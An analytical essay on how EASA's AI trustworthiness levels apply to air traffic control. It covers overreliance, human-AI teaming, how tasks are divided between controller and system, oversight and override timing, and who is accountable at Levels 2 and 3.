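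EASA addresses overreliance mainly through an objective in the ethics-based assessment, which it asks for with every system that uses machine learning. The applicant should ensure that the system "bears no risk of creating overreliance". EASA accepts reliance, where the end user trusts the system and can still oversee it, but not overreliance, where the user can no longer do so. Tests should verify that end users can oversee the system. The applicant should also assess whether controllers might lose skills and counter this with training, practice in a controlled environment and proficiency checks.

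Taken literally, EASA's requirement is impossible to meet, because no applicant could prove that a useful tool carries no risk of over-reliance. The more serious weakness is that EASA's definition and test use different criteria. The glossary defines over-reliance as relying on, depending on or trusting the system excessively, which describes behaviour, while the test concerns what the end user is able to do. A controller who could check the advice but has stopped doing so would pass the test and still be over-reliant by the definition. A test session is also likely to miss this, because people who know they are being tested tend to watch the system closely.

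EASA's other guidance for Level 1 is limited. Most of its new human factors objectives, including those on managing errors, are in its Level 2 guidance. For Level 1B, it adds initial principles for explanations, which should help controllers judge the system's advice. The research projects MAHALO and ARTIMATION tested this idea with controllers. For Level 1A, EASA relies on existing requirements for interface design. Cockpits have such requirements, but EASA acknowledges that the European regulation on air traffic services has no human factors requirements for equipment design, and instead refers developers to assessment methods from SESAR and EUROCONTROL.

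The gap matters because controllers can rely too heavily on information as well as on advice. Victor5's green marks show the controller which aircraft need less attention. If a mark is wrong, the controller may look elsewhere and have no reason to check, whereas a misplaced orange line only wastes some of the controller's time.

The runway case offers the most direct evidence, because EASA itself writes that controllers must rely on the initial target distance, which they are not trained to define. They can oversee it to some extent by watching whether the final target distance holds. But the software calculates the initial distance from the final one, so if the final distance is too small, both chevrons will be wrong and still agree with each other. The controller could compare them with the old distance table, but the tool is designed to allow smaller gaps than the table does. Protection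 therefore depends mainly on the limits built into the software, such as the radar minimum and the cautious fallback model, and much less on the controller's authority.

None of the three cases measures how controllers respond to wrong output. The climb-rate study measured predictions, the runway case sets targets for distances, and SafeTeam's questionnaires collected opinions. Researchers could run a trial that inserts a few unannounced wrong suggestions into realistic simulated traffic, and count how many the controllers accept. Repeating the trial after several months of use would show whether controllers had started checking less.

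EASA's requirement to record how the system and the end user interact could help in operation too, because a provider could use the records to track how often and how quickly controllers accept advice. An acceptance rate of 99% might mean that the advice is excellent or that controllers have stopped checking it. If they accepted advice within a second or two on conflicts that take much longer to assess, that would be a clearer sign that they had stopped checking.

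## Level 2 systems, which act while the controller can step in

A Level 2 system can choose and carry out an action while the controller watches and can stop it. EASA calls this human-AI teaming and divides it into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). The EUROCONTROL paper *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) places the critical threshold for AI autonomy in aviation between the two. A 2A system completes tasks on demand, which arguably makes it just more automation, whereas a 2B system can take the initiative and negotiate with the people it works with.

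The terms are still changing. Issue 2, which is still the reference for Level 2, calls both sub-levels "teaming". In its announcement of Proposed Issue 3, EASA describes Level 2 as cooperation and collaboration. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft uses "teaming" as another name for 2B only.

### Cooperation and collaboration compared

The sub-levels differ in whose goal the system serves and in how tasks are divided. In cooperation, developers fix the division of tasks beforehand, and the system gives feedback on what it has decided or done. In collaboration, the controller and the system can change their strategy and their division of tasks while they work.

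| | Cooperation (2A) | Collaboration (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The controller's own | Shared |
| Allocation pattern | Predefined | Adjustable in real time |
| Shared situation awareness | Not implied | Necessary |
| Communication | Feedback to the controller; dialogue is not essential | Two-way exchange is essential |
| Authority of the controller | Full | Partial |

Situation awareness is a person's current understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. Controllers call it "the picture". EASA prefers the term "situation representation" for the machine's equivalent, to avoid personifying AI, and keeps "shared situation awareness" only for ease of reading. In practice, sharing means that the system works from data that match what the controller knows.

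They can easily diverge, for example when a controller tells a pilot by radio to pass west of a thunderstorm and the system has no record of the instruction. The system will predict that the flight will follow its old route, and it may then turn another aircraft to avoid a conflict that no longer exists. A 2A system that only transfers aircraft to the next radio frequency could work despite this gap, but a 2B system that chooses turns could not.

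### Allocation scheme and allocation pattern

The allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that either the controller or the system may perform. The allocation pattern is the division in force at a given moment. For example, the scheme for an en-route sector might contain four tasks, with emergencies and storm avoidance left out because they always stay with the controller:

| Task in the scheme | Pattern on a quiet morning | Pattern during a storm |
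|---|---|---|
| Transferring aircraft to the next frequency | System | System |
| Checking that aircraft follow their clearances | System | System |
| Agreeing entry altitudes with neighbouring sectors | Controller | System |
| Resolving crossings between two aircraft in level flight | Controller | System |

A pattern assigns each task in the scheme to either the controller or the system, so four tasks allow 16 patterns. EASA keeps the set of tasks fixed at both sub-levels, but the pattern is predefined at 2A and dynamic at 2B.

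A change of pattern does not by itself make a system 2B. EASA's own cockpit example uses one pattern for the climb and another for the cruise within the same scheme. Developers could likewise specify in advance that the system takes over frequency transfers whenever the sector holds more than twelve aircraft. The controller would know the rule, and nobody would renegotiate anything during the work. EASA does not discuss this intermediate case, so an applicant who claims 2A would have to show that the patterns and their triggers are predefined.

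EASA also requires that no task belong to both the system and the controller at once. The two converging airliners show why. They will pass 3.0 miles apart if nobody acts. If the system turns the eastbound aircraft five degrees right, they will pass about 7 miles apart. If the controller instead turns the northbound aircraft twelve degrees left, they will pass about 6.5 miles apart. Either turn works alone, but if both happen at once, the aircraft will pass about 2.6 miles apart, closer than if nobody had acted, because each is turning to pass behind the other.

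### The teaming objectives

EASA lists nine objectives for teaming, HF-01 to HF-09. An introductory note links them to collaboration (2B), because EASA expects 2A systems to be about as complex as Level 1 systems. The clearest exception is HF-04, on cross-checks, whose guidance explicitly covers 2A. EASA also wants user trials at both sub-levels to show that the system's representation of the situation matches the user's awareness of it, so a 2A applicant will in practice have to meet much of HF-01. Chapter D of Issue 2 lists the levels to which each objective applies, and applicants can check there if in doubt.

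| Objective | What the system must be able to do | Example in a control room |
|---|---|---|
| HF-01 | Build its own situation representation | Combine radar tracks, flight plans and clearances, including spoken ones |
| HF-02 | Reinforce the controller's situation awareness | Show which aircraft block a requested climb and leave out the rest |
| HF-03 | Support shared situation awareness | Accept the correction that a flight will pass west of a storm |
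| HF-04 | Request a cross-check where procedures require validation | Display a planned turn early enough for the controller to reject it |
| HF-05 | In complex but normal traffic, identify a suboptimal strategy and propose a better one | Compare two solutions by time, workload and distance flown |
| HF-06 | In complex and abnormal situations, share a diagnosis, a remedy and the likely consequences | Detect that a transmitter has failed and that pilots are not receiving clearances |
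| HF-07 | Detect poor decisions under time pressure, alert the controller and assist | Warn that a hurried turn will create a second conflict |
| HF-08 | Propose alternatives and support them with reasons | Show why a descent would disturb fewer aircraft than a turn |
| HF-09 | Change the allocation pattern or accept a change | Take over frequency transfers when the controller asks |

HF-04 comes from the "two man rule", under which a second person checks certain decisions. The check catches errors and keeps the second person aware of what the first is doing. In a control room, the system therefore has to present a decision in time and in a form the controller can absorb. If the controller is on the radio, a visual prompt will work better than a spoken one.

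EASA intends HF-05 to counter cognitive tunnelling, in which a person under stress fixes on one solution and stops considering others. The controller can reject the system's proposal, and the system must then act on the rejection. HF-06 similarly requires the system to take account of the controller's arguments. A system that kept repeating a proposal after the controller had rejected it and argued against it would meet neither requirement.

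HF-07 is harder to meet. EASA suggests a system could recognise time pressure from the rate of the user's inputs or from stress in the voice. The agency also accepts that people can judge a decision only by the information available at the time. A controller may know from a pilot's remark that an aircraft cannot climb quickly, and a system without that information would class a sensible decision as poor. False warnings at the busiest moments would add to the workload that the objective is meant to reduce.

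Objectives HF-10 to HF-25 cover how the controller and the system exchange information. Most apply only if the system uses speech or gestures. A system that converses in natural language must acknowledge what the controller wants, detect possible misunderstandings and avoid interrupting other conversations. The controller must be able to switch speech off and still receive the information through another channel, such as the screen.

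### Errors and failures

Teaming creates new opportunities for mistakes. One is an error of omission, in which the controller leaves a task to the system when the current pattern assigns it to the controller. In the storm example, the system agrees entry altitudes with the neighbouring sectors until the storm has passed, and then the task returns to the controller. If the controller still expects the system to do it, an aircraft could arrive at an altitude that nobody has agreed. EASA also expects slips, such as pressing the wrong button, to matter more between 1B and 2B, because users will have more outputs to acknowledge and actions to approve.

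Under HF-26 to HF-30, the applicant should design the system to make such errors less likely, to tolerate them, to give people a chance to detect them and to tell the user about any it detects. For HF-27, EASA proposes "human-AI resource management", modelled on the training that teaches flight crews to communicate and share work. The controller must be able to see which pattern is in force and who is responsible for each task. If an AI system replaces one of two people, the provider has to review its procedures so that cross-checking stays at least as effective as before.

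When the system fails, HF-31 to HF-33 require it to diagnose the failure, propose a solution and help carry it out once the user confirms. Under HF-34, it must also inform the user that it keeps logs of failures for later analysis. However, a failed system may be unable to report anything.

*A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues, 2024) examines a failure of this kind with the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, which suggests to tower controllers the order in which aircraft should use a single runway. Since the controller takes the decisions, it is a 1B tool by EASA's rules, but the same faults would matter more at Level 2. In one scenario, the connection between the assistant and the display breaks, and the sequence on the screen stops updating without the controller being notified. The team concluded that controllers need to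 be able to see the state of the system and its connection at all times. For a Level 2 system, this favours a separate monitor that raises an alarm when regular signals from the AI stop arriving.

Two other scenarios involved no technical fault. In one, flight-school aircraft appeared unannounced, and the assistant did not add them to the sequence because they had no electronic flight strips. In the other, the sequence changed while one controller was relieving another. Kirwan and colleagues recommended adding a short briefing on the assistant to the handover checklist. At 2B, that briefing would also have to cover the allocation pattern, so that the new controller knew which aircraft the system was handling.

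### CODA, which adapts the division of work to the controller

The Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA) is a European research project on en-route control. SESAR 3 JU's *D2.2* (2024) describes a design in which people and machines share tasks, and the division changes with the controller's mental state. The process has three steps:

1. The system estimates the controller's workload, attention, stress, fatigue and situation awareness from neurophysiological measurements.
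2. It predicts which tasks are coming and how they will affect the controller.
3. If it expects a problem, it triggers a response, such as activating a digital assistant.

The prediction in the second step is important because it lets the system propose a new division of work early. If the system predicts a peak ten minutes ahead, the controller can agree to the change while traffic is still light. A system that makes the proposal only once the controller is overloaded does so when the controller has the least time to consider it.

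CODA's full concept belongs in 2B. It allocates tasks dynamically within a human-machine team, and the project assumes that the assistants will also take decisions and carry out actions. The project's stated aim is collaboration, and in case of doubt the higher level applies, although an applicant could argue for 2A if every pattern and trigger were predefined and the controller could check each decision. Classifying CODA as 2B does not show that it would meet the 2B objectives. For instance, measuring a controller's stress does not give the controller and the system a shared understanding of the traffic.

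The CODA project started at technology readiness level 1 and aimed for level 2, at which researchers have formulated a concept but not yet proved it in realistic trials. The project's scope did not include connecting the system to working digital assistants, so lower workload and higher capacity are expected but have not been measured. SESAR 3 JU also lists as major assumptions that providers may assess controllers' mental states in real time and that reliable digital assistants will exist.

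Even a good detector could intervene at the wrong time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a controller is overloaded 5% of the time, and that the detector correctly identifies 90% of overloaded minutes and 90% of normal ones. In 1,000 minutes, it will raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of its interventions will be unnecessary. If each one changed the allocation pattern, the controller would have to keep track of frequent, unnecessary changes. Asking for the controller's consent would help, but it would add another message to answer.

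### DEMA, which takes tasks that controllers delegate

Lundberg, Klang and colleagues (2025) took a more gradual approach in *Digital Assistant Concept for Enroute Air Traffic Management*. Their Digital Enroute Air Traffic Management Assistant (DEMA) takes over individual tasks that a controller delegates. The team, from Linköping University and the Swedish provider LFV, built two versions in a traffic simulator and designed a third with controllers in a workshop. Two controllers tried the first two versions. The participants on site included controllers with 25 and 35 years of experience and a third person who had trained as a controller but never worked in operations.

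The first version contacts a neighbouring sector to coordinate a route near the sector boundary. Participants found this workable, although it showed them too much detail about traffic that was not theirs.

They had more serious objections to the second version, which takes charge of one flight and resolves its conflicts with three others. Any of those aircraft could ask for a new route at any time and disrupt the plan, and the participants did not know how DEMA would react. They wanted to see which parameters it considered and how flexible it was. They also worried about losing skills if DEMA handled most situations and handed back only the difficult ones.

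In the third version, a flight from Norway to Poland cannot take its preferred direct route until it is clear of a restricted area, which can take 30 minutes. The controller asks DEMA to watch for this. DEMA then reports that the route is available and opens the existing conflict-checking tool, and the controller needs about ten seconds to check for other traffic. The participants trusted DEMA to check for restricted areas but not for conflicts. Lundberg and colleagues suggest that this trust depended on the underlying tools, or that controllers are more cautious when safety rather than efficiency is at stake. Their workshop was too small to distinguish between these explanations.

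Lundberg and colleagues aimed for Level 2 in the first two versions, with controllers delegating tasks. The prototypes used prepared dialogue windows, and the paper describes no trained model in them. Under EASA's rule that only systems with machine learning receive a level, they might have none. If a trained model did the work, the three versions would fall into different classes:

| Version | Task | Likely level |
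|---|---|---|
| DEMA-1 | Coordinating a route with another sector | 2A, if the controller can check and stop each step |
| DEMA-2 | Resolving one flight's conflicts | 2A if the controller checks every change of plan; 2B if DEMA revises the plan in relative independence |
| DEMA-3 | Reporting when a direct route is available | 1B, because the controller decides and gives the instruction |

As a delegated assistant, DEMA is best described as 2A, although that depends on the default action in its first two versions. Every dialogue in those versions had a timer, and DEMA took the default action if the controller did not respond in time. Returning the task to the controller would take no authority away, but proceeding would treat silence as approval.

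EASA's guidance on HF-04 allows this in principle, because the user of a 2A system needs only an opportunity to double-check or veto a decision. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* describes a similar EUROCONTROL example, a digital assistant for remote control towers that can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them. But controllers can use the veto only if they have seen the message. If the timer runs for ten seconds and the controller spends fifteen talking to a pilot, the decision takes effect unchecked, and the system operates like a 2B system at best.

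### Whether the controller can remain accountable

EASA holds that the end user stays accountable up to and including Level 2. This is open to question at Level 2B, because some decisions there take effect without the controller's approval. Respondents to an EASA survey named accountability among their main worries about AI in aviation.

The case for the position rests on three premises: the controller can see what the system is doing, can intervene in every action, and has enough time to do so. If all three hold, the controller could have stopped any action the system carried out, and it seems fair to ask the controller to answer for it. There are precedents for this, such as a senior doctor who answers for a trainee's work without approving every step.

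In a busy sector, the first premise can fail because attention is limited. Suppose the system issues three instructions a minute and the controller needs 12 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take 36 seconds of every minute. If the controller's own traffic takes 40 seconds, only 20 are left for checking, so the controller can check little more than half of the instructions, even though all of them are on the screen.

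The second premise is the most robust, since a controller can nearly always send a new instruction, but its effect depends on when it is sent. Suppose the system turns the eastbound airliner five degrees left instead of right, which reduces the predicted distance from 3 miles to 1. A controller who notices at once can restore the required 5 miles by turning it about 8 degrees back to the right. After three minutes the turn has to be about 12 degrees, and after six minutes about 27, even if the aircraft could change direction instantly. The controller can intervene throughout, but the larger turns leave less room for other traffic.

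The third premise is the most likely to fail, and it fails under the conditions for which providers want Level 2. They delegate work because the controller is busy, and a busy controller has the least time to check it. Delegation can still save time, since checking can be much quicker than doing the work. With DEMA-3, a ten-second check replaces up to half an hour of watching. The saving is that large because the controller checks one clear result. When a system continually revises its plans for several aircraft, the controller has no single result to check at one moment.

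Skill also affects all three premises. A controller who rarely resolves conflicts will take longer to recognise a bad solution and to find a better one. EASA therefore expects stricter measures to preserve skills at 2B than at 2A. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

EASA's position is therefore convincing for a 2A system that gives the controller enough time to check. At 2B it holds only for how controllers supervise, meaning whether they accepted a suitable division of work, watched the system as the procedures require and reacted to what they could see. They cannot reasonably answer for each decision that the workload prevented them from checking. The provider is responsible for that workload because it chooses the staffing and the amount of traffic, and so is the developer because it sets the timers.

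A concept of operations could turn this into testable limits by stating how many aircraft the system may handle at once, how long the controller must have to review an instruction, and what happens when traffic exceeds those limits. Recordings would show whether operations had stayed within them. EASA already asks for enough recorded data to identify when cooperation or collaboration broke down before an accident, including, if necessary, the controller's voice communications and images of actions at the workstation. It intends these data for safety investigations, which do not assign blame.

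EASA's ethics-based assessment covers auditability and risk management, but EASA considers other parts of accountability outside its remit. Whether a controller is liable after an accident is mainly a matter for national law, and a court does not have to base its decision on the system's AI level.

### The positions of IFATCA and the European Cockpit Association

The long-standing automation policy of the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA) conflicts with a broad reading of EASA's position. IFATCA wants controllers to retain overall control and remain active users of automated systems. It holds that controllers should not be liable for incidents caused by inaccurate data they could not check, or for a loss of separation resulting from an automated system's resolution advice.

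Putting systems that the controller cannot realistically stop in Level 3 would not fully solve the problem at Level 2, because the AI level is fixed while a controller's ability to check varies from minute to minute. A system can meet the definition of 2B in the morning and leave the controller without a realistic chance to intervene during the afternoon peak. IFATCA's exemption would cover those periods.

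A stronger reply is that a general exemption could weaken supervision, because controllers who never answer for the system's decisions have less reason to question them. Holding controllers accountable only for what they could realistically have checked meets both concerns. It protects a controller who had no time to check, while one who had time and ignored a visible error remains accountable.

IFATCA is also a partner in CODA, and SESAR 3 JU lists it among the organisations that reviewed the design and approved its submission. This shows that the federation is willing to help develop adaptive assistants, but not that it endorses 2B in operation, since the document attributes its opinions only to its authors.

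The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' associations, opposes removing the second pilot from airliners. Its objection is relevant to Level 2 because EASA's own example of a 2B system is a virtual co-pilot in an aircraft with a reduced crew. A second pilot checks the first, shares the work and can take over if the first falls ill. One could reply that EASA requires procedures with an AI system to be at least as effective as those with two people. The applicant must prove this, but the condition includes no method for measuring how effective a human pair is.

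The same issue arises in control rooms where a planning controller and an executive controller share a sector. If a 2B system assists both, each controller can still notice what the other and the system have missed. If it replaces the planner, the executive controller loses a licensed colleague who could take responsibility for part of the work, and must also supervise the system. Both arrangements would be level 2B, although the executive controller has far more to check in the second.

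## Level 3 systems, which decide for themselves

At Level 3, the controller no longer routinely checks the system's decisions. Under Issue 2 of EASA's *Concept Paper*, a person can still override a 3A system after an alert, while a 3B system has no end user.

### The boundary with Level 2

At 3A, the controller can override the system only where safety requires it, rather than intervene in everything as at Level 2. Suppose the system turns the eastbound airliner ten degrees right to resolve the crossing conflict, and the controller would prefer five degrees because that uses less fuel. The controller could change the instruction at 2B, but at 3A the ten-degree turn would stand because both turns are safe.

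A switch that turns off the whole system is therefore not enough for Level 2. The controller would have to be able to stop one turn and let the system continue with everything else.

EASA says that the override at 3A comes "upon alerting", but does not specify who or what must raise the alert. If the ten-degree turn led into a thunderstorm that the system had not detected, the system would have no reason to alert anyone. A concept of operations for 3A would therefore have to let pilots, neighbouring sectors and the controller start an override as well.

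### What Issue 2 left undecided

EASA set no objectives for Level 3 systems in Issue 2, and it provisionally distinguishes Level 3A from Level 3B only by whether an end user is present.

That test does not settle every case. For example, an engineer in a technical control room might see the system's alarms and be able to send for a repair team, but not be able to change a clearance. The engineer's presence suggests 3A, but EASA's definition of a safeguarded system requires someone who can override its decisions. The system would be 3B under the older test in Roadmap 2.0, which was based on whether people could override the decisions. 3B is also the safer answer under Issue 2, since it is the higher level.

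Even a control centre without controllers would send clearances to pilots, who can refuse any that their aircraft cannot safely follow. If pilots counted as end users of the ground system, hardly any system that controls crewed aircraft could be 3B. But a pilot oversees one flight and cannot see whether the system is keeping all the other flights apart, so it makes more sense not to treat the pilot as the system's safeguard. The applicant would have to decide whether pilots count when listing the end users and their responsibilities.

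### Remote and delegated oversight

EASA's announcement of Proposed Issue 3 describes Level 3 operations in which the end user is either remotely present or not present at all. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, the draft provides for remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert, and delegated oversight, in which an independent "operational oversight system" emulates a watchful human. These two forms seem to correspond to Levels 3A and 3B, although the post does not explicitly match them.

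According to the same post, EASA designed both forms to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises that article as requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own automation bias (the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily), disregard or override the output, and stop the system.

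Remote oversight can meet this requirement if the person has enough time and information to act on the alert. Delegated oversight is harder to reconcile with it, because a technical system is not a natural person. EASA could argue that people set the oversight system's limits beforehand and review its records afterwards, but Article 14 refers to oversight while the system is in use, so the argument would be much stronger if someone could still stop the system during operation. EASA has some room for interpretation, since the AI Act applies to aviation mainly through EASA's own rules.

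EASA had anticipated the difficulty. In a 2024 presentation, *EASA Artificial Intelligence Roadmap*, Guillaume Soudain, who manages its AI programme, outlined the scope of Issue 3. The outline paired 3A with human supervision and 3B with measures to reduce the risk of unsupervised automation. It also listed a possible "Level 3C or 4" for autonomous AI, with a question mark, as future work if Article 14 allowed it. EASA thus seems to have assumed that 3B could be made compatible with the article and that only a higher level might not be.

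The more independent an oversight system is of the main system, the more protection it offers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main system makes one dangerous error in 1,000 decisions and the oversight system misses one error in 100. If the two fail independently, one decision in 100,000 is dangerous and goes unnoticed. But suppose a tenth of the main system's errors come from faulty radar data that both systems use, and the oversight system misses all of these. The figure then rises to about eleven in 100,000. A second program that works from the same data would therefore add much less safety than expected from its own test results.

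*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with people, which take far more resources. For remote oversight of a 3A system, a checklist could confirm that the controller has an alarm and an override button, but only an experiment could show how often controllers resolve a conflict in time when the alarm sounds unexpectedly.

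EASA is not yet writing rules for Level 3 systems. Its terms of reference for the rulemaking task, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, are based on Issue 2 and its guidance for Levels 1 and 2.

### How much time an alert leaves the controller

Two airliners flying head-on, each at 480 knots, approach one another at 960 knots, or 16 nautical miles a minute. If the alert comes when they are 40 miles apart, they cover the 35 miles to the 5-mile minimum in about 131 seconds.

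A controller who was not following the traffic has several things to do in that time. The durations here are assumptions, but not extravagant ones:

1. Notice the alert and find the two aircraft on the display (10 seconds).
2. Work out what the surrounding aircraft are doing and what the system has already told them (40 seconds).
3. Assess the conflict and choose a solution (40 seconds).
4. Give the instruction by radio and hear the pilot read it back (15 seconds).
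5. Wait for the pilot and the aircraft to respond (15 seconds).

The total is 120 seconds, which appears to fit. But by then the aircraft have covered 32 miles and are only 8 miles apart. If one of two head-on aircraft flying at the same speed turns by an angle θ when they are a distance D apart, the closest they come is

D × sin(θ/2).

With the aircraft 8 miles apart, one would have to turn 77 degrees instantly to keep a distance of 5 miles. At this speed an airliner turns roughly one degree a second, and the two would meet in 30 seconds. A descent would also come too late, since the aircraft would have 11 seconds to get 1,000 feet apart. The controller therefore loses the required separation despite having done everything correctly within the 131 seconds.

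The pilots would probably be following their airliner's collision avoidance system by then. At cruising altitude, it tells them to climb or descend about 35 seconds before a predicted collision. In this example, that happens when the aircraft are a little over 9 miles apart, before the controller's instruction takes effect. Pilots have to follow the onboard system even if the controller tells them something else.

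An earlier alert changes the result considerably. A controller who had been following the traffic could skip the second step and would need 80 seconds:

| Distance at the alert | Time until the 5-mile minimum | Turn needed if the controller was following the traffic | Turn needed if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 miles | 56 seconds | Too late | Too late |
| 40 miles | 2 min 11 s | 31° | 77°, not achievable |
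| 60 miles | 3 min 26 s | 15° | 21° |
| 80 miles | 4 min 41 s | 10° | 12° |
| 120 miles | 7 min 11 s | 6° | 7° |

The angles assume an instant turn, so real turns would have to be larger, especially late ones. Whether the controller was following the traffic hardly matters at 80 miles, but at 40 miles it determines whether they can still keep the aircraft separated. Conventional conflict alerts in control centres commonly look about two minutes ahead, which is enough time for a controller who already knows the traffic but not for one who doesn't.

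Earlier alerts would give the controller more false alarms, because predictions become less certain with distance. Many alerts would also concern conflicts that the system was about to resolve by itself. But the aircraft get closer while the system tries. Suppose it instructs one aircraft when the two are 80 miles apart and waits a minute without receiving an acknowledgement. They are now 64 miles apart. If it tries the other aircraft and waits another minute, they are 48 miles apart, and the turn that the controller would need has doubled from 18 to 36 degrees. Developers would have to make the system alert the controller before its last attempt.

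The system could save time by sending a solution with the alert. The controller would then be judging advice under pressure, as with a Level 1B tool, but without knowing the traffic. Medical evidence gives some reason for concern. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Controllers may behave differently, but they would have far less time than someone reading a scan.

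These calculations cover a single conflict, but if the system fails completely, the controller takes over every aircraft in the sector. With the same assumed durations, each further conflict adds 55 seconds for choosing a solution and giving the instruction. If alerts arrived together for four head-on pairs, with the two aircraft in each pair 80 miles apart, the third pair would start to turn when they were about 19 miles apart and the fourth at about 4 miles.

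Researchers working on adaptive assistants are trying to keep controllers from losing track of the traffic. Writing about the CODA project in *Cognition, Technology & Work*, Veyrié, Hurter and colleagues describe adaptive automation as a way to preserve the controller's engagement, situation awareness and authority. A controller working with a 3A system would have lost much of all three by the time an alert arrived.

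### Why a drone's flight can end and a controller's task cannot

In EASA's drone example, the operator who ends one flight after an alert faces a much simpler decision than a controller does. The drone has nobody on board, and the operator can plan a route over places where it could come down without hurting anyone. According to EASA's guidance on the drone rules, a national authority assesses the safety case beforehand for operations that need an authorisation. Once the drone is on the ground, the problem is over, and the rest of the fleet can carry on.

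When a controller takes one aircraft away from the automatic system, this override starts a new task, unlike the drone operator's, which ends one. An airliner cannot stop in the air, so it stays in the sector at 8 miles a minute, and someone must keep it separated from all the others. Twenty aircraft form 190 pairs, and although most pairs are far apart, the controller has to know which ones are not.

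EASA's example therefore shows what 3A means, but not that it would work in a control room. A provider could get closer to the drone case by letting the system issue only clearances that would keep all aircraft separated for ten minutes even if the system then stopped working. Two airliners flying towards each other would have to be at different altitudes, or on tracks that pass well clear of each other, while still 165 miles apart. The controller would then have ten minutes to take over instead of two.

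This reserve would use up airspace, because the system would have to keep altitudes free long before anyone needed them. Quiet sectors at night could spare the space more easily than busy ones by day. The reserve would be less welcome as a general solution, since SESAR wants highly automated air traffic control by 2045 partly to handle more traffic.

### When automation should not be overridable

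Drogoul and Palanque (2024), in *Collaboration with Automation*, interpret EASA's Roadmap to mean that AI may make non-overridable decisions only as a safety tool, when the human is incapacitated. Drogoul is a human factors and safety expert at EUROCONTROL, and Palanque is a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse.

The Roadmap is less strict than that. The diagram that Drogoul and Palanque reproduce gives "loss of human oversight" as an example of when a 3B system might act, but they treat it as the only case. Issue 2 is even further from their position because it doesn't require an emergency for 3B.

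Their main argument is that AI is not reliable enough. They cite a vision system for finding debris on runways, with a reported accuracy of 93.81%, and call this poor by the standards of safety-critical systems. The detailed counts support their argument better than the percentage does. The system found 1,566 objects, missed 215 (about one in eight) and raised 134 false alarms. They add that more complex software tends to have more faults, and that it is wiser to let a new technology mature elsewhere before lives depend on it. This is only one system, and AI has improved a great deal since they wrote. But a provider would still face the burden of proof they describe, because it would have to show that its own system is reliable for its own traffic.

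Their case for locking the override when a controller is incapacitated is weaker than it looks. If the controller has collapsed, nobody is trying to override the system, so the lock achieves little. If the system wrongly concludes that a silent controller has collapsed, the lock shuts out a capable person at a critical moment. In both cases it would be better for the system to take over but let a controller take the work back with a deliberate action, which would make the system overridable.

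A better reason for limiting an override is that a person's late instruction can itself cause an accident. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing 71 people. The onboard systems had told one crew to climb and the other to descend, which would have kept them apart. A controller who did not know this told the first crew to descend, and they did. The controller was not incapacitated, but had learned of the conflict too late and lacked the information to solve it. A 3A controller who receives an alert at 40 miles could be in a similar position. Whether someone should be able to override a decision depends on whether they can still improve on it in the time left, and incapacity is the extreme case of being unable to do so.

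Drogoul and Palanque also offer a scale of seven forms of collaboration, which differ in how the human and the system share control, authority and responsibility. In the third, the human supervises and the system assists. The fourth is an equal partnership. In the fifth, the system supervises and the human assists, and the system can ask the human to perform tasks. They expect only the first three in aviation in the coming years, and they say the human remains in control of advanced automation that an operator can override. However, a 3A controller who waits to be called looks more like the assistant in the fifth form.

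### Who is accountable

EASA leaves accountability unchanged up to Level 2, but notes in Issue 2 that future Level 3 guidance will have to consider how the transfer of authority affects it. In its paper for the Asia-Pacific conference in September 2026, three months after Proposed Issue 3 appeared, EASA was still suggesting that authorities ask who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation, and whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. The two questions are linked because a person given an unrealistic role cannot fairly be held responsible for the outcome.

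Whether an alerted controller is held accountable should depend on how early the alert comes. A controller who ignores an alert at 80 miles has failed to act while there was still time. If the alert comes at 20 miles, the controller cannot restore separation, and blaming them would protect whoever set the alert distance. At level 3B, there is no controller to hold accountable.

Other people in the organisation have more time to make their decisions and can reasonably answer for them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes an air traffic control case in which experienced controllers, such as supervisors, continually test the AI, collect common errors from the sectors and decide in which situations to use it. The provider's engineers trace the causes of the problems that controllers report. If a supervisor keeps the system running in thunderstorms after repeated reports that it handles them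 badly, the supervisor is fairly clearly accountable for how it performs in the next storm, even though no one was supervising the individual clearances.

The service provider, already responsible for the controller's workload at Level 2, is the strongest candidate for overall responsibility at Level 3, because it chooses the system and benefits from the automation. European rules require each air traffic service provider to appoint an accountable manager, who has the authority to ensure that its activities are funded and comply with the requirements. This limits the risk that responsibility spread over a whole organisation ends up with nobody.

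Developers would be liable for defects, but a victim may find it hard to prove that a trained model was defective. The European Commission had proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that the Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025 and has not proposed a replacement. Developers can still be liable under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers software.

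Certifying a system does not by itself establish the authority under which it acts. In the World Economic Forum's *AI in aviation* (2026), Eding Yi argues that approval of air taxis that may fly without a pilot on board has to come with a definition of that authority. In air traffic control, a licensed person issues clearances today. A clearance from a Level 3 system would have to be the provider's own act, and the provider would have to answer for it as it would for an employee's.

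Aviation already has a rule that moves responsibility within seconds. When a pilot leaves a clearance to follow the onboard collision avoidance system, the controller is no longer responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller becomes responsible again once the aircraft is back on its clearance or the crew has acknowledged a new one from the controller. A 3A system would need an equally precise rule for moving responsibility from machine to human. If responsibility passed to the controller when the alarm sounded, the controller would be responsible for two minutes spent mostly finding out what was happening. It would be fairer for the provider to remain responsible until the controller has accepted the handover, and for the system to keep trying to separate the aircraft until then.

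## What must be explained to the controller at each level

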